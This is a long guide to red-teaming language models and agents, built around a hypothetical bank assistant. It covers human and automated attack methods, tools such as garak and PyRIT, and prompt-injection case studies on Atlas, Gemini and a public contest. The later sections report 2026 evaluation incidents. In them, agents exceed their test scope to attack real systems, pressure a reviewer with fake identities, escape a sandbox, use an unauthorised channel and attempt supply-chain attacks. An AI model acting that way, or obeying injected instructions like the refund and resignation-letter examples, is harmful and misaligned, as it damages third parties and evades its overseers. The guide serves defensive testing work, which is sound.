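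In the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers saw a few example topics and instructions to be creative and avoid obvious profanity. They did not know which of several models they were talking to. After about four exchanges, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, then moved on to another topic. By their own ratings, they succeeded about 35% of the time.

One result is a good argument for live testing. In earlier work with a fixed set of test prompts, a simple safeguard had made models noticeably less toxic. The safeguard was a prompt containing 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. It made no discernible difference against live testers, possibly because they could see each reply and try again, which made them much more adversarial than the fixed prompts.

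### What experts, native speakers and long conversations add

The gaps in that dataset partly reflect who the testers were. None of them attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. Some asked for instructions for making explosives or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those testers had a chemist's ability to tell a dangerous answer from a plausible but useless one.

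Experts also think of different things to ask and notice different problems in the replies. A fraud investigator knows the stories that real fraudsters tell to get refunds, and a mental health specialist might notice that a kind-sounding reply promises confidentiality the bank cannot provide. Their time is expensive, so the bank should save it for the harms it ranks highest and let other testers look for abusive text.

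All of the crowdworkers were based in the United States, and only one of the 115 who answered a demographic survey identified as Hispanic. A group like that will miss many failures in other languages. Native speakers know the euphemisms people use for suicide or debt, which often make no sense when translated word for word. They also know which insults are worse than the dictionary suggests, and how people mix two languages in one message. A translated test prompt tends to sound like a textbook. For each language the bank supports, having a native speaker write new conversations would be better than having one check translations.

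Longer conversations reveal failures that build up over several exchanges. When Perez and colleagues generated whole dialogues, they found that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely, and they recommended ending such dialogues as early as possible. Most conversations in the crowdworker study lasted only one to four exchanges, so they are poor evidence of how a model behaves in the twentieth exchange. A user can also spread a forbidden request over many messages, none of which looks alarming alone. However, each long conversation takes as much time as several short ones.

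### Protecting the testers

Red teamers deliberately provoke replies that most people would rather not read. Ganguli and colleagues consulted trust and safety professionals, who deal with abusive material on online platforms, and incorporated their advice. The researchers gave testers specific warnings about what they might see, let them choose topics within their own tolerance and avoid any subject, and encouraged them in the instructions to take breaks and limit their exposure.

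A smaller group had the riskier job of reading and rating other people's red-team conversations. These reviewers could preview each transcript and skip any they didn't want to read. They shared a chat channel with the researchers, so nobody had to deal with the material alone. They also earned at least $20 an hour regardless of output, because strict quotas add to the stress.

The reviewers seemed to cope well. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and several said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional and produced 49 responses from 15 people. Anyone who found the work distressing could have stopped reviewing or ignored the survey. The reviewers also saw only text, and the results are weak evidence about people who review images or do this work full time for years.

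Letting testers avoid subjects can leave serious harms untested. If everyone on the bank's team declines to role-play a suicidal customer, nobody tests the harm at the top of the list. The bank should recruit openly for that work, choose people who have agreed to it and have professional support, and limit how many such sessions each person does in a day.

### The automated loop

Automated testing replaces the tester with a program that repeats the following steps.

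1. Pick a goal, such as "the assistant approves a refund the bank does not owe".
2. Give the attacker model the goal and the record of earlier attempts, and have it write a prompt.
3. Send the prompt to the target and collect the reply.
4. Have a judge score the reply, say from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a clear failure).
5. Save the prompt, the reply and the score.
6. Use the score to influence what the attacker model tries next.
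7. Return to step 2 until a score passes a chosen threshold or the budget for this goal runs out.

The first experiment by Perez and colleagues left out step 6. The attacker model just continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The researchers then tried three ways of using the classifier's scores: adding successful questions to the list as examples, fine-tuning the attacker model on them, and using reinforcement learning to reward the attacker model for each offensive reply it provoked.

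Later methods use the score in four main ways.

| Method | How the score guides the next prompt | Access to the target | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and mutations | Keep the prompts that score well, then reword, combine or re-encode them | Usually chat only | Little beyond the calls to the target |
| Iterative refinement | The attacker model reads the reply and the score, then rewrites its prompt | Chat only | An attacker model, a judge and often 20 or more attempts per goal |
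| Quality-diversity search | Keep the best prompt for each combination of harm and style, and use it to breed others | Chat only | As for refinement, with many more attempts |
| Reinforcement learning | Change the attacker model itself so that high-scoring prompts become more likely | Chat only, or no access during training | Hours or days on specialised chips, then cheap prompts |

A template is fixed text, such as a fictional scene, with a gap for the request. GPTFuzzer starts from templates that people wrote and alters them at random, much as programmers test software by feeding it damaged files. Some methods of altering prompts need the probabilities that the target model assigns to possible next words, which suppliers may not reveal.

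In PAIR, a well-known refinement method, an attacker model revises its prompt based on why the last attempt failed, to try to get round the refusal. A variant called TAP follows several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, point out that such methods adapt well to a particular target but need many queries.

In quality-diversity search, a program fills in a grid similar to the bank's coverage grid. In Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, each cell stands for a kind of harm and a style of attack, and holds the most effective prompt found so far. The program picks a prompt, rewrites it to suit another cell, and keeps the new version if it is more effective than the one already there. A very effective prompt in one cell therefore cannot displace the prompts in other cells. People still have to choose the harms and styles,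 and the search covers only the ones they choose.

For a single product like the bank's, it is sensible to start with templates and refinement. Reinforcement learning makes more sense for a model developer, which can reuse the trained attacker on each new release.

### Why a reward for success produces copies

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker model for a successful prompt, which makes the model more likely to write that prompt again. Each repetition is rewarded too, so the model repeats the prompt more often and tries new attacks less often. A different attack might work equally well, but the model gets no reward for it until it happens to try that attack.

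In the study by Perez and colleagues, the attacker model trained with the most aggressive reinforcement learning drew offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, compared with 3.7% for the original list. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A penalty for drifting too far from the original attacker model kept the questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded.

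People respond to such incentives the same way. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their testers per set of five conversations, and some workers reused one template for requesting insults, changing only the target group and the first letter.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, addressed the problem by also rewarding prompts for being new. A simple version of such a reward is

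r = harm score + λ × (1 − greatest similarity to earlier attacks)

To measure similarity, a program turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. Identical prompts score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much novelty counts relative to harm. Suppose the bank's attacker model has already found one way to get a refund and now writes three prompts.

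| Prompt | Harm score | Greatest similarity | r when λ = 0 | r when λ = 0.5 | r when λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known trick, reworded | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.925 | 1.05 |
| New trick, less reliable | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 2.80 |
| Harmless poem about boats | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 2.90 |

With no novelty term, the reworded trick scores highest and the attacker model keeps producing it. With λ at 0.5, the new trick scores highest. Once that trick is in the record, an exact repeat scores only 0.70, which favors looking for another. With λ at 3, the poem scores highest and the search is useless. In this example, any λ between about 0.31 and 2.6 puts the new trick first, but the engineer won't know the range in advance. One precaution is to add the novelty bonus only when the harm score passes a threshold, which would leave the poem at 0.05 for any λ.

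Hong and colleagues used a more elaborate reward that compared wording as well as meaning, added a bonus for randomness, and summed the similarity to all earlier attacks instead of taking the highest. Summing can make copies hard to detect. If there are 1,000 earlier attacks and the typical similarity is 0.2, a new attack has a total of about 200, and an exact copy of an earlier one has a total of about 200.8. Small variations in the other similarity scores can easily hide that difference.

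In their tests, the method provoked about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning when the target continued film reviews, and its prompts were far more varied. When the targets followed instructions, it provoked more toxic replies than ordinary reinforcement learning, again with more varied prompts. A rival method that rewarded varied replies from the target did not produce varied prompts.

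*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on. Scoring each prompt by its similarity to the closest past attack probably doesn't solve this, because almost any prompt will resemble something in a long enough record.

### Separating the goal from the tactic

Two prompts can be about different subjects and still use the same trick. For example, a hidden instruction to pay a refund and one to reveal an address have different meanings, so a similarity score based on meaning may treat the second as new. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that their attacker looked diverse by the usual measures but relied on a small set of tactics.

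One team split the work into two steps. A language model first produced a long list of varied goals, each with its own criterion for success, and the team then trained an attacker model to achieve them. For a prompt injection, the goal might be to make the assistant urge the user to exercise daily. A judge model would answer "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and its probability of a yes became the attacker's reward. For unsafe content, the team averaged this probability with the score from OpenAI's general moderation tool, so that an attack had to achieve its particular goal and also break the general rules.

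The attacker model then made several attempts at each goal, one after another, and could see its earlier attempts. It earned a reward for succeeding and for differing from those attempts in style or tactics, regardless of subject. The resulting attacks were effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods.

The method also suited prompt injection because it had a separate criterion for each goal. A prompt injection attacker might want almost anything, so no single classifier can recognise success. OpenAI has since trained an attacker against its browser agent.

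### AutoRed, Red-Bandit and a general-purpose attacker

Many automated methods start from a list of harmful requests and disguise them, which tends to keep the attacks close to the original list. To get more variety, *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, October 2025) started from descriptions of people instead. Its attacker model, Mistral Large, wrote each request from the point of view of a particular person, such as a pharmacist or an engineer.

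The researchers tried a small batch of these requests on six small models and scored each request by how many models gave a harmful reply. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict that score from the request alone, which let them screen further requests with much less computation. They sent low-scoring requests back to the attacker model for rewriting. This step is wasteful but works; in one test, a round of rewriting raised 618 of 50,000 requests from a score of zero to five or six.

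The team kept 820 requests with a score of six and tried them on eight larger models that had not been used in the process. The attack success rate was 82% for GPT-4o, 44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 64% and 84% for the other six. The results for GPT-4o and Claude are the most informative, because most of the other models came from the same families as the small models. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the same requests and asked only whether they were risky, it recognised 70% of them, so it had answered many requests that it could have identified as dangerous.

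Ziakas and colleagues trained ten small add-ons for one attacker model, Mistral 7B, each specialising in a style such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. During training, a safety classifier rewarded requests that looked unsafe, without using a target model's replies. In a comparison of reward designs, training took 24 hours this way and 42 hours when the reward came from a target's replies. All the training ran on a single A100, a chip that many universities have.

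Red-Bandit has to find which attack style works best on each target. This is a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, and the bank faces the same problem when it chooses among known jailbreaks. The researchers tried two rules for choosing a style. One usually picks the style with the best record and occasionally picks at random. The other gives extra credit to styles that Red-Bandit has seldom tried.

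With the second rule, Red-Bandit succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4o within ten attempts, compared with 82% for Atoxia, an earlier method. On the first attempt, it succeeded on 30%, compared with Atoxia's 48%, because it had not yet learned which style to use. These tests counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. On another benchmark, where a trained classifier judged the replies, Red-Bandit succeeded on 51% to 88% of requests within ten attempts, depending on which of six open models was the target.

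Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the chosen styles to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but the most frequently chosen style differed between their two selection rules. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, one rule chose uncommon dialects 71% of the time, while the other chose historical scenarios most often. The results also differed for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The most frequently chosen style may reflect an early lucky success as much as a real weakness, so an engineer should test each style equally often before drawing conclusions.

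Most attacker models learn to provoke only the kinds of harm that an existing classifier can recognise. In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train one that could pursue any attack goal described in plain language (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*). For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then learned to write the attacks by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

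On the goals used in training, which were mostly kinds of abusive text, the best version succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for Qwen3-8B without the training. On new goals, such as writing malware or importing software packages that do not exist, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the new goals. The drop from 85% to 29% may partly reflect differences between the tests, which used different judges, and the new goals may be harder. But training also helped much less on the new goals, raising the success rate by about 8 percentage points instead of 51.

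This training used two machines with eight H100 chips each and took about 15 hours per pass through the data. Three passes, which gave the best results on familiar goals, would take about 720 chip-hours. Success on some new goals peaked earlier, so the extra training may have made the attacker more specialised. A novelty reward improved variety and success on new goals in one setup but made training collapse in another. Each setup was run only once, so it is hard to know why.

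The gains transfer to new targets better than to new harms. AutoRed's requests worked on model families that were not used to select them, and Red-Bandit needed only a few attempts to adapt to a new target. Only the NVIDIA study tested new harms separately, and the improvement was modest. The targets in all three studies were small or old by late 2026, and most had no separate classifier in front of them. The bank should treat a trained attacker only as a source of ideas until it has tried the attacker on its own product.

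### What PyRIT and garak automate

Few teams need to build the loop from scratch. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) surveys the available software and the parts of a complete red-teaming system. Two of the best-known packages, garak and PyRIT, are free and suit different stages of the work.

garak is a scanner. It comes with probes, which send prompts designed to provoke a particular kind of failure, and detectors, which check the replies. An engineer connects it to a model, chooses the probes and gets a report on which ones succeeded. This is a quick way to find out whether old, public attacks still work. It does not tell the bank whether its assistant pays refunds it shouldn't, because no standard probe knows the bank's refund policy.

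Somebody also has to read the replies, because automated detectors can misjudge them. Padmakumar and colleagues found that garak's malware detector only checked whether a reply contained code, because no program can reliably decide whether code is malicious. In an early experiment, their attacker model learned to ask vaguely for a script "for security purposes" and was rewarded even when the code it got back was harmless. The detector also missed code in languages such as PowerShell.

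PyRIT, which Microsoft's red team built for its own operations, is more of a toolkit. It supplies collections of prompts, converters that translate or encode them, ready-made strategies such as PAIR and TAP, and scorers for the replies. It can run multi-turn conversations and store them in full. The bank's engineer would still have to connect it to the assistant, write the goals, choose a strategy, define a wrongful refund for the scorer, and set a spending limit. That takes several days of work, but it lets the bank test for harms specific to its product.

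### Combining people and machines

Comparisons between people and machines give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with questions that paid testers had written for an earlier study. The questions from one version of reinforcement learning matched the human questions in difficulty and variety. But 36% of the human questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones. People tended to provoke the chatbot by being rude, while the attacker model found more polite questions that drew bad replies. That makes the model useful for finding failures that an ordinary customer might encounter.

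*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest advantage for automation. The system evolved prompts by mutation, under rules that forced it to cover six categories of failure and avoid repetition. With the same number of queries to one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 confirmed failures, while experts testing by hand found 12. This is good evidence that a well-designed search can cover known categories faster than people, but weaker evidence about finding new ones, because the researchers chose the six categories in advance and built the system around them.

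AutoRed's comparison looks even more one-sided, with human-written prompts succeeding less than 10% of the time on every model. Those prompts came from fixed public collections, some of which may have leaked into training data, and nobody adjusted them to the model's replies. The results show that old lists of harmful questions are weak tests, but they are little evidence of what skilled testers can do.

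A large human effort can have blind spots too. While informally testing their own models, Ganguli and colleagues found that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character worked well, but their crowdworkers' dataset contained no attacks of this kind. Automated attackers, by contrast, often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. A person who sees a new but unsuccessful idea may know how to fix it.

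The best arrangement is therefore for people to find new kinds of failure and for attacker models to explore each kind thoroughly. The bank could start with a few days of testing by a group that includes a fraud investigator, a mental health specialist and native speakers. An engineer would then turn each distinct failure they find into a goal for the attacker model, with its own success criterion. Meanwhile, garak can run the old public attacks.

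Suppose the testers find 15 distinct failures and the attacker model writes 10 variations on each. With up to 20 attempts at each variation, the loop needs at most 3,000 calls each to the assistant, the attacker model and the judge. That is 9,000 of the 20,000 model calls in the plan, which leaves room for a quality-diversity search over the empty cells of the grid.

People should then read a sample of the results, including some that the judge marked as harmless. They should group the successes by tactic, because 200 successful prompts may use only three tactics. If one of the tactics is new, a tester can spend an afternoon developing it, and the engineer can add the result to the list of goals for the next night's run.

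## Testing applications and agents

Most of the searches described so far look for bad replies. An application that reads documents, remembers earlier conversations and uses tools can also take a bad action, sometimes while its reply looks normal. People usually call such an application an agent when it carries out a task over several steps with little supervision. The bank's support assistant is a simple agent.

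Testing a model on its own misses many failures of the applications built on it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models, and points out that a model could be safe by the usual content standards and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. "Forward this message" and "refund this purchase" are ordinary requests that become harmful only because of who wrote them and what the application can do. A tester can't learn either of these by just chatting with the model. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model that obeys every hidden instruction can do much less damage in an application with no tools.

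If an assistant has memory, an attack may not cause harm until a later conversation. For example, a malicious receipt might cause the bank's assistant to save a note that a customer has approval for all future refunds. No improper refund is issued at first, so the test appears to pass. To catch the problem, the tester has to open a new conversation without the malicious document and ask for a refund that the bank does not owe.

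### Following an injection to its effect

In the bank's threat model, for example, the fraudster's receipt contains a hidden instruction to pay. Several things have to happen before any money moves, and the tester should record each one.

| Step | What to record | In the bank's test |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | The source, the exact text that reached the model, and who could have written it | An uploaded receipt, including the hidden line |
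| Instruction followed | The passage the model acted on, and the evidence for that | The hidden line; the refund disappears when the tester deletes it |
| Tool called | The tool's name, the details sent to it, and its response | The refund tool, with an amount and an account number |
| Permission used | Whose authority the call relied on, and whether anyone approved it | The assistant's own right to issue refunds without staff approval |
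| Effect | What changed outside the model | One penny moved between two test accounts |

Where an attack fails matters as much as the fact that it failed. If the document reader skipped the hidden line, the test did not measure the model's resistance. If the model called the refund tool and the tool rejected the account number, the model is still vulnerable, and the next tool the bank connects may have weaker checks.

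It can be hard to tell whether a model acted on a hidden instruction in its input. An assistant might approve a refund because of that instruction, or because the customer's question sounded like a complaint. The simplest check is to replay the conversation with and without the hidden instruction. The model's written reasoning can suggest an explanation, but it is weaker evidence than this comparison.

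Testers should check the bank's ledger for the effect, because the assistant may announce a refund that never happened or fail to mention one that did. Similarly, Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Gemini invoked the function that sent private data to the attacker, not if it only printed the text of the function call.

### Scoring the harm and the user's task separately

An injection test has two results: whether the harm occurred and whether the agent finished the user's task. All four combinations are possible.

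| | User's task completed | User's task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm occurred** | The agent summarises the inbox and also forwards a private email | The agent forwards the email and never writes the summary |
| **No harm** | The agent summarises the inbox and ignores the injection | The agent stops, or a safeguard blocks the whole inbox |

A team that checks only for a good summary will count a test run as a success even if a theft also occurred, and users are least likely to notice a theft when they still get the summary. Counting only harm will lead a team to favour a safeguard that blocks everything.

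Suppose the bank runs 100 conversations, each with a malicious receipt and an ordinary question about it. Without a document filter, the assistant issues 12 wrongful refunds and answers 91 of the questions. A strict filter cuts the refunds to 1 and the answers to 58, while a milder filter gives 3 refunds and 90 answers. The strict filter prevents more harm, but the bank may still prefer the milder one, especially if it adds another check on refunds. The bank should also test both filters on honest receipts, which are far more common.

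Some runs end just short of harm, such as when the agent asks the user to confirm a payment. The tester should record these runs separately and repeat the scenario twice, once with a simulated user who approves everything and once with one who reads the request properly. The difference between the two results shows how much the product relies on its users paying attention.

Near misses are also useful during the search. Shi and colleagues found that success or failure alone gave their attacker model too little guidance, so in one method they measured how many changes would turn Gemini's output into the function call they wanted. A call to the right function without the private data scored better than an unrelated reply. They used this score only to guide the search and still judged success by the actual function call.

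### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in. In its agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types as the user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work on this agent.

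1. It drafts an injection intended to cause a particular harm, such as an unauthorised bank transfer.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across the text during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the trace to revise the draft, then runs the simulation again.
5. After several rounds, it commits to a final attack. Training reinforces the strategies that succeed.

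The trace makes the revisions useful. A harmful task may take dozens of steps, and the attacker could not tell from a bare report of failure whether the agent ignored the injection at once or nearly finished the task. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because the company does not show outside users the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI reports that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports.

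In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. During this task, the agent opens the email, treats the instructions as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI uses successful attacks in two ways. It trains new versions of the agent against the best automated attacker, focusing on attacks that currently work, so that the agent learns to ignore injected instructions and follow the user's request. Engineers also study the attack traces for weaknesses outside the model, and may then change the monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context or other safeguards. By the time of the post, a new class of attacks had already led OpenAI to give all Atlas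 users a newly trained agent and strengthen the safeguards around it. The company can also use real attackers' techniques in the same process.

OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update. The demonstration shows that the attacker found at least one serious failure, and the new strategies suggest that it added to the human testing. But readers of the post can't tell how much safer the update made Atlas, or whether the agent became worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved.

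### What Google measured on Gemini

Google DeepMind's report gives the kind of numbers that OpenAI left out. In each scenario, a user has a conversation with Gemini that contains private information, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of an email or calendar event. The attacker has written an injection into that email or event telling Gemini to send them the private information. The attacker does not know what the information is or what the user said earlier.

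The same injection therefore has to work in many different conversations. For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 prompts with invented conversation histories and separated them into groups for developing and testing the attacks. They calculated the success rate of an injection x as

success rate of x = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / n

where n is the number of test conversations, and A is 1 for a conversation in which Gemini really sends the right data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. With 500 test conversations, an injection that works in 350 of them scores 70%. The team reported the best injection that each search method found, since a real attacker would use the best one too.

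In every scenario, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to develop. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The team attacked the new model with the refinement method TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that make success more likely. These are the success rates for stealing a passport number.

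| Where the injection was | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Google describes this as an average reduction of about 47%, but the drop was 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The average is a poor guide to the remaining risk because an attacker can choose TAP. In the calendar scenario, the best attack on the new model worked almost as well as the best attack on the old one. This may be partly because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

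Shi and colleagues had also collected 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The attacks in the table, by contrast, were adaptive, meaning that the search adjusted them to the model under test. The team acknowledges that without these adaptive attacks it would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

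The pattern was similar but less consistent when eight separate defences were tried on Gemini 2.0. Adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight comparisons, the defence may have given the adaptive attack's search misleading feedback without making the model safer. Testers should therefore run fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones.

One of the more effective defences was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, it limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But some users want an agent to share their private information, such as sending a passport number to a travel agent. The warning could interfere with that, which is another reason to score the user's task separately.

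These tests targeted the core models, and the injection always reached them. Google's products had additional safeguards, so the percentages do not show how often an attack on a real user would have succeeded. Both models are also old now. The gap between 18% and 94.6% is the more lasting result because any team that reuses last year's attacks could make the same mistake.

### A public competition with 1.8 million attacks

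Public contests, like automated attackers, can test agents at scale. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge made the initial decisions, and human experts considered appeals.

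*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model eventually failed in every kind of behaviour tested. Attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions, while instructions hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions with tools, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 4.2% through the chat and 36.8% through outside data. The scenarios were not identical for both routes, so the comparison isn't exact, but a team that tests only the chat box leaves out the more dangerous route.

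The organisers kept 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt produced violations in 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100% for most models, including some that had not been in the contest. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. One template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded in 58% of the behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

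In the contest, neither a model's size nor its general ability reliably predicted how well it resisted attacks, so the bank should not assume that a more capable model from its supplier will solve the problem. It could reasonably start its own tests with attacks that worked on other companies' models, then adapt them to its refund tool. The bank should not treat the contest's percentages as forecasts, because participants earned money for successful attacks and the models are now out of date.

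### Keeping a test from causing real harm

If an agent has real tools during a test, a successful attack makes it take real actions. The basic precautions are fake accounts, simulated tools, an isolated network and spending limits. The bank, which already plans to use invented customers, might also connect the refund tool to a test ledger and deliver all of the agent's email to one internal mailbox. The passwords and keys in the test system should not work anywhere else.

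In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Similar incidents could happen in any test of a capable agent, although none of these began with an attacker's prompt injection.

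Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Irregular had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. In four runs, Claude broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An OpenAI model attacked a real website in Irregular's tests after a similar coincidence of names.

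A test environment may have internet access even if the model has been told it is isolated, so before each test an engineer should try to reach the internet from inside the environment by every available route. Fictional companies should have domain names that can't belong to anyone, such as names ending in .example or .test, which internet standards reserve for this kind of use. Engineers should also record which runs had network access. Anthropic found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth in a set of runs with network access that the search had missed.

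A tester also can't rely on the model to notice the mistake and stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then dismissed the idea. A newer research model stopped, but only after breaking into a company's application. During its run, Mythos 5 also tried several ways to get money for a phone number. All failed, but the attempts are a good reason to keep working payment methods out of a test and to enforce spending limits outside the agent's control.

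AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test; Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

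AISI had not told the agents what they could use the internet for. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the prompt did identify the practice networks and some systems that were out of bounds. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but a technical restriction is safer. If an agent needs specific software packages, the tester can put copies inside the test environment or allow connections only to an approved source.

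Some agents also left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. One of the two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol involved an access token that another company's agent had left behind. Testers should reset the environment and cancel its credentials after every run. Otherwise one run can affect the next, making the testing unsafe and the results unreliable.

Impossible tasks seem to make such behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. AISI had accidentally made some of its own tasks look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in some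 runs where they had the information they needed. Testers should check that each task has a permitted solution and give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

Someone also has to monitor tests while they run. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff then contained it within about an hour. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not know how significant those signs were. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm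 is false. The bank's emergency rule should name a person who can stop a test without asking permission.

### Simulating the whole environment

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used a tool called Petri to test it in an environment simulated entirely by language models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra received a cybersecurity task and could try to act on outside systems, but another model wrote every response, and no action reached the real world. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

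*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests for supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people will install. Astra created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. AISI found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The tests let AISI study behaviour like that in the July incident without putting another software project at risk.

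The 29.2% applies to those scenarios with the classifiers off, so it is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. A simulated website may also respond in ways a real one would not, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently. Simulations are most useful for testing actions that would be too dangerous to allow in a real system and for comparing models under the same conditions.

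The bank can combine several environments, depending on what it wants to learn.

| Environment | Best use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A model simulates every tool | Exploring many attacks, including very harmful ones | The responses may be unrealistic |
| A copy of the application with fake accounts and a closed network | Measuring how often an injection causes a refund | The copy may differ from the live service |
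| The live service with the testers' own accounts | Confirming a few important findings | A mistake could affect real customers |

If an injection looks promising in the simulation, the bank should try it on the copy next, because the bank can only find out there whether its actual refund software accepts the call.

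## Judging responses and interpreting success rates

After a search, the bank has thousands of saved replies. Before anyone reads them, the team should write rules for deciding which ones are failures. "Gives bad financial advice" is too vague, because two reviewers will apply it differently. A more usable rule is that the assistant fails if it recommends a particular investment, loan or pension transfer, even with a disclaimer, and passes if it only explains what a pension transfer is. Including a few borderline replies, with the team's decision on each, will resolve more disagreements than lengthening the definition.

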